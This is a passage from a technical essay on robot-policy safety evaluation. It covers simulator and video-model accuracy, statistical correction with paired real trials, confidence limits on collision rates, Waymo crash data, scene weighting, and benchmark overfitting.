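Simulated success or collision rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. If a simulator halved every collision rate, the correlation would be perfect, but a policy that collided in 4% of real episodes would pass a 2% limit. In *DREAM* (2026), tests in simulated copies of real scenes ranked three policies correctly on each of two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but the simulated success rate was 7–14 percentage points too low for five of the six policy-task pairs.

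All of these studies compare task success. A simulator that predicts success well may still predict collisions badly, because success and collisions can change separately, as they did for π0.5 in LIBERO-Safety. To trust simulated collisions, an evaluator therefore has to compare them with real ones.

### Video models as simulators

Some researchers now replace the physics engine with a video model. The model receives the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images, and the loop repeats. Nobody has to build a 3D model of each object, which makes it much easier to add a pair of scissors or a hand to the scene.

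In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes such a model good at evaluating policies. They chained 324,000 generated clips into roughly 11,000–16,000 complete episodes of 20 to 30 clips each, and three people scored each episode against the real outcome. Realistic frames mattered less than whether the video kept following the robot's commands over a long episode. For example, if the gripper in the video drifts 2 cm from its commanded position, the video is useless for judging a near miss, however realistic it looks.

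Video models can also show successes that would not happen in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing models tended to show the robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. A version trained to correct this reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator, not real robots. The same kind of error could lead a video model to show a glass staying in the gripper when it would actually slip out.

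Simulators can underestimate or overestimate how well a policy performs on real robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google's Veo simulator ranked eight robot policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) also found that pretrained video models underestimated policies, and reports a correlation of 0.87 after further training. *DreamFAR* (2026) found overestimates, with a correlation of 0.71 over six policy-task combinations, and both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the error for the policy and tasks being tested.

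The Veo simulator is also limited for safety testing because its episodes last eight seconds, which is too short for most chores, and it handles contact with small objects poorly. In one clip, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

### Correcting 1,000 simulated episodes with 50 real trials

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots. The evaluator draws scenes at random, runs most of them only in simulation, and runs a few both in simulation and on the real robot. The estimate is

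(1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ).

The first part is the collision rate in *N* simulated episodes. The second is the average difference between the real result *y*ᵢ and the simulated result *f*ᵢ in *n* paired trials. Each result is 1 if there was a collision and 0 if there wasn't.

Suppose a policy collides in 4% of 1,000 simulated episodes. In 50 separate paired trials, it collides in five trials in reality and three in simulation, all three of which are among the five. The simulator missed two collisions in 50 trials, or 4%, so the corrected estimate is 4% + 4% = 8%.

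The simulated collision rate was 6% in the 50 paired scenes and 4% in the larger sample, which suggests that the paired scenes happened to be harder than average. The method allows for this difference. Both simulated rates are lower than the 10% seen in the real trials.

The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 50) = 5.6 percentage points.

The two terms under the root differ only in the number of observations. With one-twentieth as many observations, the paired trials contribute 20 times as much variance, or 95% of the total. More simulation therefore barely helps, as the table shows. The last two rows assume that the proportions stay the same.

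| Evidence | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated episodes only | 4% | ±1.2 points |
| 50 real trials only | 10% | ±8.3 points |
| 1,000 simulated episodes and 50 pairs | 8% | ±5.6 points |
| 1,000,000 simulated episodes and 50 pairs | 8% | ±5.4 points |
| 1,000 simulated episodes and 200 pairs | 8% | ±3.0 points |

The first row has the smallest margin and is probably the furthest from the truth.

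The gain depends on the simulated robot colliding in the same scenes as the real one. If the three simulated collisions had happened in scenes where the real robot didn't collide, the estimate would still be 8%, but the real and simulated results would differ in eight pairs instead of two. The margin would grow to 11 points, which is wider than it would be without the simulator.

With so few collisions, the margin is only approximate. An exact calculation for two missed collisions in 50 gives an upper limit of 13.7% for the true share, which would put the collision rate near 18%, compared with 13.6% from the simple formula. Badithela and colleagues use a method whose guarantee holds for small samples. In their tests, the intervals from a simpler alternative contained the true value less often as they added simulations.

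Rare collisions are even harder to check. If none occurs in 50 paired trials, the formula gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty, although the simulator could be missing collisions in up to about 6% of scenes. Paired trials are more useful for hard cases, with a separate correction for each group, or for more frequent events such as near misses. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) uses near misses in a worked example for driving, with 17 in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%).

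### What the method has saved so far

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored how much of each pick-and-place task the robot completed, not whether it acted safely. For a policy trained on a single task, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Combining 60 pairs of real and simulated trials with 700 extra simulations gave an interval 14% narrower than the real trials alone, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over a quarter. For π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over a fifth.

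Without π0's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The robot did well from nearly every other position, and the simulator could not predict the few differences between them. A safety evaluator may face the same problem with a good policy, because the policy's few collisions may depend on details the simulator gets wrong.

Driving simulators can do much better because they can reconstruct a recorded drive. In *Sim2Val* (2025), 138 paired recordings at junctions gave as narrow an interval as 807 real recordings would have alone. The correlation was 0.995, far higher than for either robot policy.

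Pairing also requires the evaluator to recreate a real scene in the simulator, which can take more work than running the trial. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a small network to predict the result from a photograph of the starting scene. For a block-stacking robot, they trained it on 5,000 simulated episodes of a different policy and 100 real ones, then applied it to 200 photographs of scenes that the robot never attempted. This reduced the variance of the estimated success rate.

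The real scenes have to be a random sample of the conditions the claim covers. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead chooses which camera angles, table heights and object positions to try within a budget of 100 trials. This can be efficient, but an evaluator who picks scenes because they look dangerous has to weight the results, as in importance sampling, before using them in the correction.

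### Real trials without real injuries

Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenVLA in which 2,500 real episodes took 100 hours of human work, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that rate, 50 real trials would take about two hours. Even so, many VLA papers report only 10–20 real trials per task, according to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*. Twenty trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%.

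The harder problem is that testing whether a robot hurts people could hurt someone. Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing unsafe by definition and expect safety cases to rely heavily on offline tests. The usual compromise is to search for dangerous scenes in simulation and rebuild a few with props, as Google's researchers did with the hand and the scissors. A prop has to look real on the robot's cameras and be harmless or replaceable if the robot hits it.

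| Hazard | Possible substitute | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand in the robot's path | Silicone hand on a motorised rail, with a force sensor | Flinching and grabbing; the policy may treat it as an object |
| Boiling water | Dyed water at room temperature | Steam on the camera lens |
| Kitchen knife | Blunt blade with the same shape and shine | How deeply it would cut |
| Toddler | Child-sized dummy on a low moving platform | Sudden changes of direction |

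Testers of industrial robots measure impact by letting the arm strike a device whose spring and rubber pad imitate the stiffness of a particular body part. They can compare the reading directly with the limits in ISO/TS 15066. A hardware speed limit, a fence and a person at the stop button protect the staff. But a test at half speed supports a claim only about half speed, so at some point the robot has to hit a silicone hand at the full speed at which it could hit a person's hand.

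### Waymo's record on the road

Field data don't raise doubts about realism, because the people, floors and weather are real. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to figures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). They passed 200 million in February 2026.

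The most recent comparison with human drivers is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports their finding that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. An earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

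Jang compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so the analysis can include companies that don't publish their mileage. It uses 828 crash reports from 2021–2024 that American regulators require for automated vehicles. Two types made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes. The share was 23–46% as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 19–56% as large for single-vehicle crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

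A language model sorted the crash reports by type, and its labels were correct about 74% of the time where Jang could check them. Jang's checks suggest that these errors don't explain the shortage of single-vehicle crashes, but the checks are less conclusive for turning crashes.

The reports also contain traps that a robot registry could easily repeat:

- Tow trucks took away only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes and the other vehicle in 159. Fleets collect any car that can't resume driving by itself, so a tow doesn't show that the crash was severe.
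- About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, and an empty car has no passengers to injure. This accounts for about 42% of the apparent advantage in the share of crashes with an injury.
- Companies describe driverless operation differently. One obvious way to select driverless crashes from 2021–2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and a single crash from another company.

Even Waymo's mileage is too small to support some conclusions. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate they would cause about two over Waymo's 170.7 million miles. Insurance data on injuries are also limited, with two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, 92% fewer than expected for human drivers. Two claims could occur by chance even if the long-run average for that distance were seven, which would make the reduction about 70%.

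### Incidents and hours of use for robots

General-purpose robots seem to have no public record like this. American employers must report a death at work within eight hours, and an amputation or a hospital admission within a day. Manufacturers of consumer products must report defects that could cause serious injury. Regulators would learn of some robot injuries through these rules, but the rules don't require anyone to record the policy version, the instruction or the number of hours that similar robots worked without incident.

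The number of robots sold is a poor substitute for hours of operation when calculating injury rates. If only a small share of the humanoids sold do useful work, as the earlier estimate for 2025 suggests, dividing injuries by robots sold could make the working robots look several times as safe as they are.

A robot maker could voluntarily report safety data, as the UN rules will require of vehicle manufacturers. It could log hours by task, software version and site, how often people were within reach, every protective stop, and every contact above a set force. Near misses would be the most useful data at first, because a low rate of serious injury takes years to confirm. For example, 1,000 robots working two hours a day work 730,000 hours a year. Even if they caused no serious burns, it would take about four years to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours.

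The logs would also help check the simulator. If a robot knocks over a glass in someone's kitchen, the maker can rebuild the scene and see whether the simulated robot does the same.

### After an update, a new gripper or a new site

Four years is much longer than the life of a policy version. Jang treats each release of Waymo's software as a sudden change in the risk being insured. A robot evaluator has to decide which earlier results still apply to the current version.

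| Change | Usually still valid | Needs new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Scenes, acceptance limits, speed limits enforced by hardware, injury thresholds | All results that depend on the policy, including the paired trials |
| New gripper | Scenes, exposure data | Grasping, slipping, contact force, stopping distance, the simulator's accuracy |
| New site | Braking and force measurements, results for conditions that both sites share | Exposure, new layouts and objects, a sample of paired trials |

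Results from earlier versions of a policy can make tests of an update more precise. Luo and colleagues had 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions of a driving policy and 200 from the current one, all from a detailed simulation used in place of real driving. They trained a predictor on the old results and used the new ones to correct it. This reduced the variance by 38%, making the estimate about as precise as one from 325 new results alone. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the update has changed the policy's behaviour, but it needs results from the new version, so old results can't replace new tests.

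Running both versions on the same scenes also helps. Suppose the old version collides in 40 of 1,000 simulated scenes. The new one avoids 12 of those collisions but collides in 30 other scenes, for a total of 58. If the two rates, 4.0% and 5.8%, came from separate sets of scenes, chance could just about explain the gap. Because the scenes are the same, the developer can compare the results scene by scene, and chance is very unlikely to produce 30 changes for the worse and only 12 for the better. The developer can also examine those 30 scenes to find out what went wrong.

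A new gripper changes the task even if the policy stays the same. *Tabero* (2026) replayed LIBERO tasks in a second simulator and got success rates close to the originals. After the researchers fitted a gripper with touch sensors and limited its force, success fell, especially on delicate tasks. A gentler grip may protect an egg but drop a full jug, so the evaluator has to repeat the spill and drop tests as well as the force tests.

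At a new site, the same robot encounters situations at different frequencies, so the evaluator has to reweight the earlier results with local exposure figures. In Jang's insurance-pricing model for Waymo's four cities, each city's own crash record gets a weight of only 12–46%, and the rest of the estimate comes from the model's prediction for a similar city. The first kitchen a robot works in has no record, so a cautious maker would begin with a short list of tasks and a low speed limit, then add tasks and raise the limit as the logs accumulate.

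## What a collision rate on curated scenes can and cannot certify

Suppose a robot gets through 200 test episodes without a collision. Even if the scenes are perfectly realistic, chance limits what this result can show. If the true collision rate is *p* and the episodes are independent, the probability of 200 clean episodes is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. For a policy that collides in 1.5% of episodes, that is about 5%, so the tester can only just rule out such a policy at 95% confidence. After *n* clean episodes, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is

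*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Episodes | Upper limit after no collisions | Upper limit after one collision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |

The limit applies only to scenes drawn in the same way as the test scenes. If the tester placed cups at random all over the table, the 1.5% limit does not apply to cups that people leave near the edge.

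### Ten tasks or 200 episodes

Benchmark episodes are also less independent than the formula assumes, because they come from a few tasks. In SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues ran each policy on ten tasks per LIBERO suite, with 20 episodes per task. If each task were either always safe or always unsafe, 200 clean episodes would count as only ten independent observations, and the upper limit on the share of unsafe tasks would be 26%.

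Real results also cluster, though less extremely. In one test of π0.5, 29 of 200 episodes were successful but unsafe, and 24 of those came from two of the ten tasks. The usual formula gives this 14.5% a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the ten tasks were a random sample of what a household might ask for, the standard error would be about 8 points, because another ten could easily include four tasks as unsafe as those two, or none.

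Even the starting positions can matter a good deal. In their main test, Fan and colleagues found that π0.5 was safe in 75.5% of episodes on the LIBERO-Spatial suite. It was safe in 85.0% when they later tested it on the same ten tasks with other starting positions and a longer time limit. Each test had 200 episodes, and chance alone would not usually produce a gap of 9.5 points.

### Thirty million hours and 275 million miles

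For rare harms, the claim is usually a rate per hour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives the ISO 21448 rule for a test that allows no events:

τ = −ln(α) / *A*,

where *A* is the acceptable rate, α is the accepted risk of passing a system that isn't good enough, and τ is the length of the test. With α = 5% and the European Commission's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, τ is about 30 million hours. By comparison, 200 LIBERO-Spatial episodes in SafeVLA-Bench's main test last at most 37 minutes in total. A robot with no violations in that time has shown, at best, that it commits fewer than about five per hour.

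The rule assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate, and that the test covers the relevant scenarios. If the hazardous behaviour occurs once, the system has failed, and the developer can't keep testing until the average looks better. If a developer who sees one event extends the test to 47 million hours, the correct length for a plan that allowed one event from the start, the risk of passing a system exactly at the limit rises from 5% to 7.6%.

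Good systems would often fail the test too. A system with half the acceptable collision rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the acceptable rate 74% of the time.

In automated driving, people usually trace this argument to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. The report calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they match or beat the American rates for human drivers, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

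| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

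A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the human fatality rate used for comparison changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end.

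The fleet size is the easiest assumption to challenge. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, accepts the conclusion but questions the fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But those cars would already be in everyday use, so the public would be taking part in the test. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) likewise warns that it may be impossible to measure the safety of such cars accurately until large numbers are on the road.

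Curated scenes make dangerous situations common, so testers see enough collisions to estimate a rate sooner. They then have to work out what that rate implies about ordinary use.

### The mix of scenes decides which policy looks safer

Suppose a tester runs two policies in three kinds of scene. All the numbers are invented.

| Scene | Policy A collides | Policy B collides | Share of actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
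| Empty table | 2% | 6% | 95% |
| Person reaching in | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar object | 10% | 10% | 4% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of each scene would report a collision rate of 10.7% for A and 8.7% for B, so B looks safer. Weighted by actual use, the rates are

A: 0.95 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% + 0.04 × 10% = 2.5%
B: 0.95 × 6% + 0.01 × 10% + 0.04 × 10% = 6.2%

and A is clearly ahead. But knocking over a cup is not as bad as hitting somebody's arm. If every collision in the reaching scenes is with the person, and the tester counts it as 50 times worse than the others, the expected harm per episode is

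A: 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.20 × 50 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.123
B: 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 50 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.111

and B is safer again. Neither policy changed, and the tester didn't run a single extra episode.

The last result depends on rather fine judgements. B comes out ahead only if hitting a person is at least 38 times as bad as another collision. Even if it is 50 times as bad, A comes out ahead if people reach in during 0.7% of episodes instead of 1%, and few households could say which of those rates applies to their kitchen.

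If one policy had the lower collision rate in all three kinds of scene, no weighting of the scenes could reverse the policies' ranking. A buyer can ignore the mix of scenes only in this case, and only if each kind of scene is fairly uniform. "Person reaching in" covers both slow and fast hands, and the ranking might depend on the speed.

Real benchmarks show the same reversals. In the results that Fan and colleagues report, π0.5 is safe in 98.0% of episodes on LIBERO-Object and 75.5% on LIBERO-Spatial. Another model, X-VLA, is safe in 93.5% and 84.5%. If a share *q* of the robot's jobs resembles the Object suite and the rest resemble the Spatial suite, the two are equally safe when

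75.5 + 22.5*q* = 84.5 + 9.0*q*,

which makes *q* two thirds. With equal weights X-VLA is ahead, but a buyer whose robot mostly does jobs like those in the Object suite should prefer π0.5. Each gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce. With 18 policies to choose from, though, some pairs would probably cross over by luck.

Overall scores on robustness benchmarks have the same problem. *RoboSeed* breaks down its model's 80.0% success rate on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks. The model succeeded in 60.8% of tasks with a changed starting pose and 65.7% with a moved camera, but in about 94–95% with different lighting or backgrounds. An arm with a fixed camera and starting pose would mostly meet the changes that the model handles well, but on a mobile robot the same model might do much worse than 80%.

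For the same reason, neither Waymo's unweighted scenario set nor Autoware's passes in the licensing test can be turned into a crash rate.

### Situations that nobody tested

A tester who knows the shares can turn group results into a limit on the overall collision rate. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of actual use that falls into tested group *i*, *u*ᵢ the upper limit on the collision rate in that group, and *w*₀ the share of use that falls into no tested group. The overall rate is then at most

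Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *w*₀.

The last term counts in full because the robot could collide every time in situations the tests don't cover. If 2% of use is untested, no amount of testing on the other 98% can guarantee an overall collision rate below 2%.

The next table shows this for a robot with three tested groups and no collisions in any of them. For all three limits to hold with 95% confidence, each has to hold with about 98.3% confidence, so the limit for 300 collision-free episodes is 1.36% rather than 1%.

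| Clean episodes in each group | From tested groups | From untested situations | Limit on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.33% | 2% | 3.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.13% | 2% | 2.13% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 2.01% |

Increasing each group from 3,000 to 30,000 episodes takes 81,000 more episodes and lowers the limit by 0.12 points. Adding a group that covers half of the untested situations would lower it by nearly one point, provided the robot performs as well there.

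The full 2% is far too pessimistic as a prediction, because a robot is unlikely to collide every time it meets something new. A tester could instead assume that the robot collides in at most 20% of untested situations, which would reduce their contribution to 0.4%. The tester should then state in the report that the 20% is an assumption.

Collision rates can be very high in new conditions. π0.5's rate was 83% in SafeLIBERO, but with the familiar obstacles of LIBERO-Safety it collided in only 2.7% of episodes. As a rough guide, if 98% of use resembled those LIBERO-Safety episodes and 2% resembled SafeLIBERO, the overall rate would be 4.3%, and more than a third of the collisions would come from that 2%.

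The formula also assumes the shares are known. The tester can estimate *w*₀ from request logs, as with the 22 kinds of request that appeared exactly once in 30,000, but that estimate covers only requests missing from the logs. The tester has to add the share of requests that are in the logs but not in the tests, and allow for error in both.

A developer has three ways to reduce the untested share or its effect. The robot can stop or decline when it meets an untested situation, provided the tester has checked that it recognises such situations. The tester can draw episodes at random from actual use, which in principle leaves nothing out but requires many episodes to estimate how often rare harm occurs. Or the developer can limit the consequences. If a speed and force limiter prevents the arm from breaking a bone whatever the policy commands, untested situations add to the rate of broken bones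 only if the limiter fails. The limiter doesn't prevent harms unrelated to speed or force, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

### Practising for a public test

The analysis so far assumes that the policy and the test are independent. In practice, developers can see public benchmarks and have an incentive to do well on them.

LIBERO makes it especially easy for a model to score well by replaying what it practised, because the test tasks barely differ from the training tasks. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with a string of random letters, the robot still fetched the salad dressing. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that a robot running a newer model similarly reverted to the task it had trained on when the instruction asked for a different one.

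Good models now score too close together on the original LIBERO benchmark for it to distinguish them. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that several recent models score above 98% on it, whereas strong recent models score only about 40–55% on the more varied RoboCasa. Only 16.7% of the papers in the survey report confidence intervals or anything comparable, so readers often can't tell whether a one-point improvement is more than noise.

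The gap between familiar and altered tasks is closing. In October 2025, the best model that Fei and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus without extra training succeeded in 69.6% of tasks. *CogACT2* (2026), from November, lists 84.4% for π0.5, 82.2% for Cosmos Policy and 79.5% for VLA-JEPA, all without training on the altered tasks. When the starting pose is changed, π0.5 succeeds in 73.6% of tasks, compared with 6.6% for the older π0.

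Much of this must be real progress, since a jump that large is hard to get by luck. But LIBERO-Plus has been public for a year, and developers can use their scores on it to choose between designs without training on it. The progress is also uneven. π0.5 handles changes in lighting and background best, at 96.2% and 94.1%, but these are the weakest categories for the model in *Leap-VLA*, at 53.5% and 55.6%.

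Choosing a policy by its test score can make it look safer than it is, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a policy that all have a true collision rate of 5%, and tests each on 200 episodes. Each version will collide ten times on average, but the luckiest will typically collide about five times. The developer picks that version and reports a rate of 2.5%, half the true one. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for the developer having picked the best of 20 results.

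Developers can also train models to raise their safety scores. Cui and colleagues trained the models on some of LIBERO-Safety's tasks before testing them. Fan and colleagues show that the scoring rules can be used to create training data. They recorded 1,600 episodes of π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial and labelled each one safe or unsafe with the benchmark's checks. From these they made 607 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe successful episode from the same starting state, and trained the model to prefer the safe one.

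The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, which reached 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%. Fan and colleagues report both the best run and the average, but a developer who published only the best run would have overstated the improvement by nearly four points.

Nearly all the unsafe successes in the training data involved pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm, and the final test used new starting positions for the same ten tasks. The model has therefore learned to nudge fewer objects in those tasks. This is useful and may well carry over to other tables, but the test can't show whether it does. It also can't show whether the robot has become any gentler with people, because the scenes contain no people.

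A tester can protect a benchmark by publishing the logical scenarios but keeping the concrete ones secret and drawing new ones for each evaluation. Developers could still practise on the published ranges, but if those match actual use, they would be practising for the job. If the ranges are unrealistic, keeping the scenes secret doesn't help much. Even a secret set becomes less useful if developers can submit unlimited versions and see each score.

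### What a curated rate does support

With these limits in mind, a tester can still draw several useful conclusions from curated scenes.

A collision rate on curated scenes can certify that a failure exists. If a policy hits a hand in one of these scenes, it can hit hands, regardless of how common the scene is. Curated tests are much better at finding such failures than random ones. A policy that collides in 60% of runs of a hard scene will do so at least once in three runs 94% of the time, whereas a tester sampling ordinary tasks might wait years for the same situation to arise. If the scene was simulated, the tester has to reproduce the failure on a real robot, because the simulator may have caused it.

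Comparing two versions on the same scenes is also sound, because both face the same mix. In the best of the three training runs, unsafe successes fell from 29 to 11 on the same 200 test episodes, with the same random seeds. The comparison should still be made task by task, because the total can fall while some tasks get worse. Fan and colleagues also tried a simpler form of the training, which reduced the total from 29 to 24. Unsafe successes fell from 15 to 6 on one task but rose from 1 to 5 and from 9 to 11 on two others. A household that mostly needed those two tasks would have been safer without the update.

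Regression checks reuse scenes that earlier versions failed, to see whether an update has brought old failures back. The failure rate on these scenes does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the developer chose them for their failures. The developer also needs to run each scene enough times to detect a remaining fault. If a scene used to produce unsafe behaviour in 59% of runs, as the RedVLA scenes did for π0.5, and the fault is unrepaired, there is a 97% chance of seeing it within four runs. If the update has only reduced the rate to 10%, the developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

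Finally, a curated rate can put an upper limit on the collision rate within a stated sampling scheme. For the robot at the start of this section, an accurate statement would be: "Over these ten tasks in this simulator, with objects placed at random within these ranges, this version collides in less than 1.5% of episodes, at 95% confidence." Without those qualifications, the 1.5% figure is unsupported. To draw conclusions about a home, the tester also needs the shares, the severities, the untested remainder and a comparison with real robots.

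### Driving tests and crash ratings

These requirements may seem unreasonably strict compared with the evidence people accept elsewhere. In Britain, a learner gets a driving licence after about 40 minutes on the road with an examiner, on a route with a few junctions and one or two set manoeuvres. Learners don't have to drive 275 million miles first. A new car gets its crash rating from a handful of staged collisions at fixed speeds. If a few curated scenes are enough for drivers and cars, a robot that passes 200 would seem to deserve the same trust.

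Driving tests and crash ratings show that a small test can support a large decision, and requiring direct proof of a very low injury rate before any use would keep almost every new product off the market. But they work because people already know a good deal about how their results relate to what happens on the road.

Much of that knowledge, for a crash rating, is physics. Kalra and Paddock explain that engineers can test a curtain airbag in a laboratory, but not a self-driving car, because the airbag is far simpler and they can define and recreate its operating conditions. Engineers measure how fast the airbag inflates and how much it holds at different temperatures and impact angles, then confirm the results in crash tests. A steel frame that holds up at one speed will behave much the same at a slightly lower one. Researchers have also compared ratings with road deaths and found that people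 in better-rated cars die less often in comparable crashes.

Passing a driving test is limited evidence of safety, and licensing authorities treat it that way. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones in the months after they pass, so many places restrict their passengers or their driving at night. The test is acceptable because millions of people have passed it and police and insurers know how often they crash, so each new driver joins a population with a known record. Kalra and Paddock could look up those human crash rates for their calculation.

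A driving examiner can also assume many abilities that the test never checks. A learner who stops for a cyclist in one street will recognise a cyclist in the next, and someone who can turn left and can change gear can do both on request. Robot policies don't reliably support this kind of inference. In one of the demonstrations by Zhou and colleagues, a model put a bowl on the stove and turned on the stove when given each instruction separately, but consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both.

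The number of copies also matters. A driving test that misses a bad driver lets through only one, whereas every robot running a policy with a hidden fault has that fault. The robots may all meet the triggering condition in the same week, for instance when a popular shop starts selling a new kind of transparent kettle.

A short test for robots may still be possible, but someone would first have to measure how well it predicts harm or near misses in use, by running it on several policies whose records in real homes or warehouses are already known. The evidence so far concerns task success, and *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* found that it holds only for the set-ups researchers have checked.

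A measured link between test scores and collisions in use can also stop holding. If developers start training on the test, a score that used to predict few collisions may only show that the policy has seen the test before. A new model design or a different kind of home could also weaken the link. Crash ratings have a similar problem because manufacturers design cars with the tests in mind. The problem is milder for cars because one that does well only at the tested angle still has a stronger frame, whereas a policy that has learned to avoid one bottle on one table may not have learned to avoid anything else.
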